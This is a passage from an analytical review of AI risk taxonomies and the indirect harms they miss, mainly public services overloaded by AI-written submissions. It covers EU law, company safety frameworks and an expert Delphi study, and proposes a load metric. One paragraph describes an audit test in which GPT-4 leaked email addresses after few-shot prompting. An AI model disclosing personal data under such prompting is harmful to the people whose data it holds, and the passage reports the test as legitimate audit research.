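A third explanation comes from *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation*, a short, deliberately provocative paper in which Berman, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue that taxonomies steer evaluators towards harms they can detect by testing a model on its own. Harm to society depends on where people use a system, but people use chatbots in almost every setting. Evaluators therefore fall back on testing the model, which all those settings have in common.

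Auditors have a practical reason to do the same. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) describes an audit firm's list of harms, with 70 current subcategories, each defined so that a single test procedure can assess it. Its main example is leaked personal data. In published tests, an early version of GPT-4 was given email addresses. It never disclosed them when simply asked, but did so in 84% of trials after seeing three examples of a model doing so. An auditor can turn that percentage into a grade, but has no such test for a backlog at a public office.

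The firm also has a category for overreliance, loss of skills and loss of meaningful human control, but is leaving it out of the public list until it has done more work on how to assess these harms. Galdon Clavell and colleagues acknowledge this and say their most developed entries reflect the systems they have audited most often. A court that receives chatbot-written lawsuits is unlikely to commission such an audit, because it does not operate the chatbot.

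A preference for testable harms cannot explain all the gaps. In the Repository, 77% of overviews include at least one socioeconomic or environmental risk, and most of those risks are impossible to test on a model alone. Many authors evidently list harms without knowing how to measure them. The preference probably affects which listed harms get evaluated more than it affects which harms get listed.

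Berman and colleagues have two further objections to using taxonomies for evaluation: writing a separate taxonomy for each technology, such as image generators or speech models, implies that the technology is the main cause of harm and that its developer is the main person who should act. They invite readers to imagine taxonomies for different social settings instead. These would help cover overload, because anyone listing what could go wrong in a benefits office would think of a backlog almost immediately. Schmitz and colleagues found their cases in a similar way, by going through public services one by one.

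The other objection is that listing unlike harms together encourages developers to trade one against another. For example, a company might collect more text in an Indigenous language so that its model works better for speakers, but some Aboriginal and Māori communities care more about controlling their language data than about access to the technology. The developer can measure the model's performance, but has no special authority to decide which interest should take priority.

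Berman and colleagues therefore want governance to come first. Affected communities would deliberate over how to use AI, with taxonomies as one input. They leave the practical details to others. Indirect harms complicate this proposal because the people affected may not form a community. Tenants in a queue do not know one another, and most would not think to attend a meeting about chatbots. The staff who run the queue would be easier to find and could describe the problem from experience.

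### Copying from earlier lists

Later authors may also repeat the gaps of earlier ones. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) describes DeepMind's taxonomy as one of the most widely used. By November 2025, the 2021 version had 1,106 citations on Google Scholar and the 2022 version had 668. Slattery and colleagues used the 2022 version as the starting point for their 24 subdomains, partly because it and its related papers were cited so often.

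They extended it when risks from other documents did not fit, most often adding entries for AI safety failures, security attacks and competition between developers. But a database built this way misses any harm that all of its source lists leave out, and a harm that only one or two of them mention may disappear into a broader entry.

Li and colleagues also started from earlier taxonomies, including Google DeepMind's from 2023, but they found overload because they compared those taxonomies with incidents. Copying can therefore explain why a gap lasts, but not why it arose. Copying is also hard to distinguish from several authors independently overlooking the same harm.

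### Whether the lists came too early

The simplest explanation is timing, since many influential lists were written before ChatGPT's release, when few people had seen an institution struggle with AI-written text. If timing were the main reason, coverage should have risen afterwards. The table shows how many overviews from each period include the three nearest subdomains, leaving out two documents without codable risks.

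| Subdomain | Up to 2022 (16 overviews) | 2023 (25) | 2024–2025 (31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information pollution | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Loss of human agency | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 3 | 6 | 14 |

Coverage clearly increased only for the devaluation of human effort, from 19% of the earlier overviews to 45% of the later ones. Part of that increase may come from disputes over AI art and copyright, which fall under the same heading. Coverage of information pollution stayed at 16% to 19%, and coverage of the loss of human agency fell slightly, from 38% to 32%. The numbers are small and the later overviews are not a random sample, but these figures do not suggest that the gaps are closing by themselves.

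Authors can also list a harm before it happens. About half of the risks in DeepMind's 2022 list were ones the team had anticipated but not observed. The two most recent of the seven overviews, from 2025 and 2026, still have no entry that covers overload, even though Clarkesworld closed to submissions in February 2023. A lack of examples might therefore explain why the early lists left overload out, but not why the recent ones did.

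### Who gets asked

Only two sources give something like overload its own entry, and their methods suggest a better explanation for its absence elsewhere. The study of 499 incidents and *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) both started from accounts of what AI had done to people, many of whom had not chosen to use it. *Move Fast and Mend Things* built its taxonomy from Reddit comments and includes "Unlabelled AI Content Flooding and Slop". Most overviews start from a technology or from other researchers' lists, so they are less likely to pick up harms to people such as an editor with too many stories to read.

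Two studies are not much evidence, and complaints also miss some harms. The Reddit taxonomy has no entry for environmental harm, perhaps because users don't see how a chatbot's electricity is generated. Lost signals are also hard to notice. If an employer rejects an applicant because good letters no longer count for much, the applicant gets the same rejection as everyone else and has no specific complaint to post.

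## Whether the gaps matter for law, company policy and research

A gap in an academic list of harms matters mainly when people act on the list. Some lists determine what a company tests before releasing a model, what a regulator can demand, and which risks researchers compare. Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, include defining harm and setting policies on which harms to prioritise among the decisions that shape how an organisation's AI behaves. They expect these decisions to reflect the organisation's surroundings, so a company that answers mainly to investors may notice different risks from one that answers to a profession.

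Some policies do not list specific risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) contrasts policies that name particular risks with an American document that only describes the characteristics of trustworthy AI. An organisation that follows such a document may investigate overload but has no particular reason to do so.

### The EU's definition of systemic risk

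The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". Under Article 3, the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

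Overload could meet the condition on effects. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles people to have EU bodies handle their affairs within a reasonable time, so a long backlog at the European Ombudsman arguably affects a fundamental right. More uniform public debate could count as harm to society as a whole. A job market in which able newcomers can no longer stand out could also count, though the case for that is weaker.

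All three harms have difficulty meeting the condition on cause, because less advanced models can also write a clear complaint or a tailored cover letter. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) makes the same objection about large-scale discrimination and invented information, which can also come from ordinary models. The condition suits indirect harms especially badly because they tend to grow once a capability has become cheap and common, and by then newer models have usually surpassed it.

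The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, as it did for many of the language models on the market. A company may therefore have to assess a chatbot's model for systemic risks without having to consider how many letters people write with it. Agents could change this if only the most advanced ones could find the right office, fill in its forms and chase a late reply unaided, because the resulting surge would then depend on frontier capabilities, at least for a while.

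The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, completed in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with these duties. It names four risks that companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Homogenisation is closest to manipulation, but by manipulation the Code means the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, and nobody plans for thousands of essays to drift towards the same view. The Code also asks companies to look for other systemic risks, including risks to society as a whole. A company could choose to add overload, but it would then have to manage a risk that its competitors could ignore.

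The Act deals with weakened institutional judgement in its rules for high-risk systems. These cover AI that assesses claims for public benefits or helps judges apply the law, and they require oversight by people who know they may rely on the system too much. The rules could help a caseworker who has to approve a model's drafts, but PPC Land reports that EU institutions agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties until 2027.

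Hacker and colleagues think an older law, the Digital Services Act, handles systemic risk better. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its four risk categories are illegal content, fundamental rights, civic discourse and elections, and the protection of minors and public well-being, and none of them depends on how advanced a model is. The civic discourse category could include homogenised debate on a large platform. The Act would still not apply to a pile of cover letters or a queue at a housing office, because neither is on a platform.

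### What company safety frameworks cover

The largest AI developers also publish safety frameworks, in which they commit to certain safeguards once a model reaches a given level of capability. They revise these frameworks often, so any comparison needs to give the date of each version.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. To be tracked, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Overload does not meet at least the last condition, because a backlog builds up over months and an office can clear it by hiring staff. A lasting loss of variety in how people write might be impossible to remedy, but nobody has shown that it would be severe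 in this sense.

The first version of the framework, from 2023, also tracked persuasion. OpenAI removed that category in 2025 and said it would deal with the problem through its usage rules, such as limits on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, left persuasion out of its Responsible Scaling Policy because it considered the capability too poorly understood. The May 2025 version of that policy has thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction and for automating AI research. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, alongside weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and loss of control. But it classes manipulation as misuse, so an accidental slant in a writing assistant would not obviously count.

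Three companies thus treated the same capability in three different ways, and none of these versions includes wider effects on institutions as a reason to hold back a model. Companies can also change their commitments. Saeri, Graham and colleagues, whose survey of experts is discussed below, illustrate how self-regulation may fail with a 2026 report in *Time* that Anthropic had dropped its "flagship safety pledge".

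The companies study wider effects in separate research. Google DeepMind staff wrote the 2023 taxonomy that includes a layer for systemic impact, OpenAI staff measured how much text their colleagues' agents produce, and Anthropic's Economic Index reports which tasks people use Claude for. This research could reveal an indirect harm early. But most of it covers users rather than the people who receive the text users produce, and the frameworks would not require the companies to respond to a worrying result.

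### What 272 experts rated

Research priorities also depend on lists. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several anonymous rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. The study had 272 participants from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

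They rated the 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository. For each risk within their own expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they would add pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

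Without new measures, the five risks with the highest average severity were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Their averages ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5, so their order means little. They differed more in the chance of catastrophe, which was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information. False information is mostly an accident in this report's terms, because a more accurate model would produce less of it.

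Information pollution, loss of human agency and the devaluation of human effort, the three subdomains nearest to indirect societal harms, ranked outside the top five, so each averaged no more than 3.44. The experts still gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe with pragmatic measures in place. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried.

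The results differed on a separate question, where all the experts, whatever their expertise, could choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Information pollution was chosen by 21.6% of them, as was dangerous capabilities, whereas random choices would have given each risk at most 12.5%. "Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked eighth among these concerns but only twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about risks outside their own field, or that the severity scale may miss part of what concerns them.

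Experts could not rate overload separately because it has no subdomain, but some mentioned it anyway. One, commenting on false information, mentioned open-source software projects struggling with false bug reports written by AI. Another described information pollution as "too much, low-quality or fake information", although the form's definition covered only personalised misinformation. Their ratings may therefore include some concern about volume, but nobody can separate it out.

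### A scale of deaths and dollars

The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, damage to infrastructure, and harm to rights and democratic norms. A harm is catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses, or something comparable such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The scale has no column for delay, lost skills, less varied culture or shared knowledge.

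Suppose a late reply costs each tenant $50, and 4,000 tenants are waiting at the imaginary complaints office. The total is $200,000, which the scale rates as "minor". If a thousand offices had the same backlog, the total would be $200 million, which is "severe". The rating depends on whether an expert considers one office or all of them, although each tenant loses the same amount either way. It also depends on whether the expert counts a month's wait as a direct financial loss, which many might not.

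The ratings also don't reflect how many kinds of harm a risk could cause. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several kinds. A risk that does six kinds of minor harm therefore gets the same rating as a risk that does only one.

The baseline for measuring harm is also uncertain. One expert, commenting on systems that work worse for some groups, asked whether harm meant an absolute loss or being worse off than in a world without AI. The choice can change the assessment of any risk that also brings benefits, such as better access to complaint procedures.

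Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture the thresholds for security risks than for gradual social change. But the scale does not put every gradual harm at a disadvantage. Concentration of power was among the top five, and even with pragmatic measures, experts still gave environmental harm a 12% chance of catastrophe and inequality an 11% chance. Both can be expressed in money fairly easily. In a comment quoted by PPC Land, one expert calculated that a year of unemployment for only 200 graphic designers earning $50,000 each would exceed $1 million. The total would actually be $10 million.

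Some diffuse harms may also deserve their low rank. A pandemic that kills a million people is far worse than a million late letters, and a sensible scale should reflect that. A low rank is more doubtful for harms that could become very large without ever causing an obvious disaster, such as a profession slowly losing its expertise.

Another subdomain in the study, the welfare of AI systems, was on the list of risks but did not fit the rating scale. The experts rated it, but their comments showed that they had interpreted the question differently. Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their main charts and warned readers not to conclude from the low ratings that the risk was unimportant. Adding "overloaded institutions" to the list without a suitable scale could produce equally unclear ratings.

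### The case for longer lists

Researchers may never measure a harm that no list mentions. The Delphi study took its risks from the Repository, which took them from earlier overviews, so the experts did not rate harms that those overviews had missed. Officials who use these ratings to decide what to fund would see no figure for overload, and could easily mistake that for a low rating. Sarkar and Faik's method has a similar weakness. It starts from the pressures on an organisation and ends by matching them to a catalogue of harms, so an analyst may overlook whatever the catalogue lacks.

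There is little direct evidence, though, that listing a harm leads people to measure it, and some evidence that people can find and act on harms that aren't listed. Schmitz and colleagues found 84 cases of strained public services, although hardly any overview listed this harm. arXiv and STOC changed their rules because their own staff and committees saw the submissions arriving.

A taxonomy is more useful for harms that leave no such trace, such as lost signals and the decline of shared knowledge, so omitting overload matters less than omitting those.

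### The case for shorter lists

Developers have little control over many of these harms. A request for help with a valid housing complaint doesn't show whether the office has a backlog, and refusing it would hurt a tenant who has done nothing wrong. The tenant could also switch to another chatbot. One Delphi participant thought the panel had overestimated what developers of general-purpose models can do about information pollution, but argued that the same companies could do more through the way they offer their products to the public.

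A developer would also find it hard to show that it had met a requirement as broad as "the model must not weaken institutions". Hacker and colleagues cite critics who worry that duties about systemic risk already create an appearance of control while leaving it unclear which risks exist. Adding vague harms to those duties would make that problem worse, and staff who write reports about them would have less time to test whether a model helps people make weapons.

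A longer list of harms also does not show which ones to address first. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes two works on AI catastrophes with opposite advice. The advice in one is to prioritize research on superintelligence, and in the other it is to spend the resources on risks from more limited systems instead.

Courts, schools and agencies are often better placed to act because they have the records, can redesign a form or an exam, and know which delays do the most damage. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study, likewise notes that safeguards on models alone may not solve structural problems, which may also need competition policy, labour protections and other public measures.

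But the experts gave most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They gave much less to "affected stakeholders", who in one expert's view lack the power to reduce the risk. That is true of a tenant in the queue. The office is also affected but has more power to act, although this depends on money that somebody else controls. If agencies took on all the responsibility, taxpayers would cover the costs instead of the companies that profit from chatbots.

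These arguments support using different lists for different purposes. A list used to block a model's release needs to be short, with a clear test for each entry, and adding homogenisation to it would achieve little. Regulators, statisticians and research funders can use a much longer list to decide what to watch, provided that each entry explains how the harm arises, what to measure and who should act.

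### A model entry for overloaded public services

The table shows such an entry in full. The entry's main measure is load, which is the amount of work arriving each week divided by the amount that staff can do.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Harm | People wait longer for decisions, including people who have never used AI |
| Mechanism | AI makes submissions easier to write but not equally easy to decide, so work arrives faster than staff can do it |
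| What to exclude | Fake claims (misuse) and invented laws or cases (accidents) |
| Measurable sign | Load = submissions per week × minutes of staff time each needs ÷ staff minutes available |
| Warning level | Load above 1 for four weeks in a row |
| Check on AI's role | Ask a random sample of people whether they used AI, and whether they would have written without it |
| Responsible body | The head of the service publishes the load; the ministry that funds the service must reply within a month |
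| First responses | Publish answers to common questions, shorten forms, add staff |
| Safeguard | First-time applicants and people from poorer areas do not lose out |

In the imaginary complaints office, staff have 40,000 minutes a week and each complaint takes 40, so they can decide 1,000 a week. Before chatbots, 950 letters arrived each week, a load of 0.95. With 1,200 letters, the load is 1.2. The warning comes after four weeks, when the backlog is 800, and leaves sixteen weeks before the office breaks its promise to reply within four weeks. Requiring four weeks in a row avoids false alarms. If letters arrive independently, an office that averages 950 a week would receive more than 1,000 by chance in about one week in twenty, but almost never in four consecutive weeks.

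Counting letters alone would not show the effect of longer ones. If the office still received 950 a week but each took 44 minutes, the load would be about 1.05, and the office would break its promise after about 20 months.

The warning is useful even if the office doesn't know whether AI is the cause, because it has to deal with the queue either way. Finding the cause matters for choosing a remedy and for comparing services. Asking people whether they would have written without a chatbot comes closer to the right comparison than using an AI-text detector, although people may misjudge the answer.

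The safeguard is there because an office could lower its load simply by driving people away, for instance with a new fee.

Developers would have a small role. They could publish how often their chatbots direct people to particular public bodies, in totals that reveal nothing about individuals. Such figures would have given the European Ombudsman some warning. Developers could also make short letters the default for official complaints. If the office received 1,200 letters that took 44 minutes each, its load would be 1.32. If shorter letters brought the time back down to 40 minutes, the load would fall to 1.2. This would not clear the queue, but it would not disadvantage the tenants.

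### How the entry compares with other proposals

Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, proposes something similar for organisations that run AI systems. They would translate each value, such as fairness, into a number they can measure, set a limit for it, monitor it continuously, and give a governing body the authority to step in. One example is a system that helps a hospital decide which patients to treat first. Basir limits the gap between groups a and b in the share of urgent cases that the system misses (FNR, the false-negative rate):

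|FNRₐ − FNR_b| ≤ ε.

If the system misses 8% of urgent cases in one group and 5% in another, the gap is three percentage points, so the hospital would have to act if the limit ε were two points. The rule that load must not stay above 1 also sets a numerical limit, and a limit on gaps between groups would be a good way to make the entry's safeguard precise.

Basir's hospital can adjust its system or switch it off, but the complaints office does not run the chatbots that its correspondents use and can change only its own forms, staff and procedures. Basir's method therefore fits weakened institutional judgement better than overload, because in the former case the office runs the model itself and could, for instance, limit how many drafts a caseworker has to approve in a day.

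Hacker and colleagues offer a broader test for systemic risk, with four criteria: the scale of the damage, whether it is collective, whether it may be irreversible, and whether it can spread in complex ways. Overload across many services would meet the first two. It is usually reversible, but it can spread, since people who wait too long write again to ask what has happened. The levels at which Hacker and colleagues say such risks arise mostly involve models that fail, or platforms and institutions that build AI into their work. An office that receives good letters from other people's chatbots fits neither description, so the framework would need another level for recipients.

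Entries for the other gaps are possible, but it is less clear who would be responsible for them. For lost signals, a recruitment site could report each year how much a tailored letter still improves an applicant's chances, as Galdin and Silbert measured on Freelancer.com. For homogenisation, an exam board could compare how similar this year's essays are to one another with how similar essays on the same question were before 2022. Both organisations have the data but no duty to analyse it, and a recruitment site that sells an AI writing tool may prefer not to.
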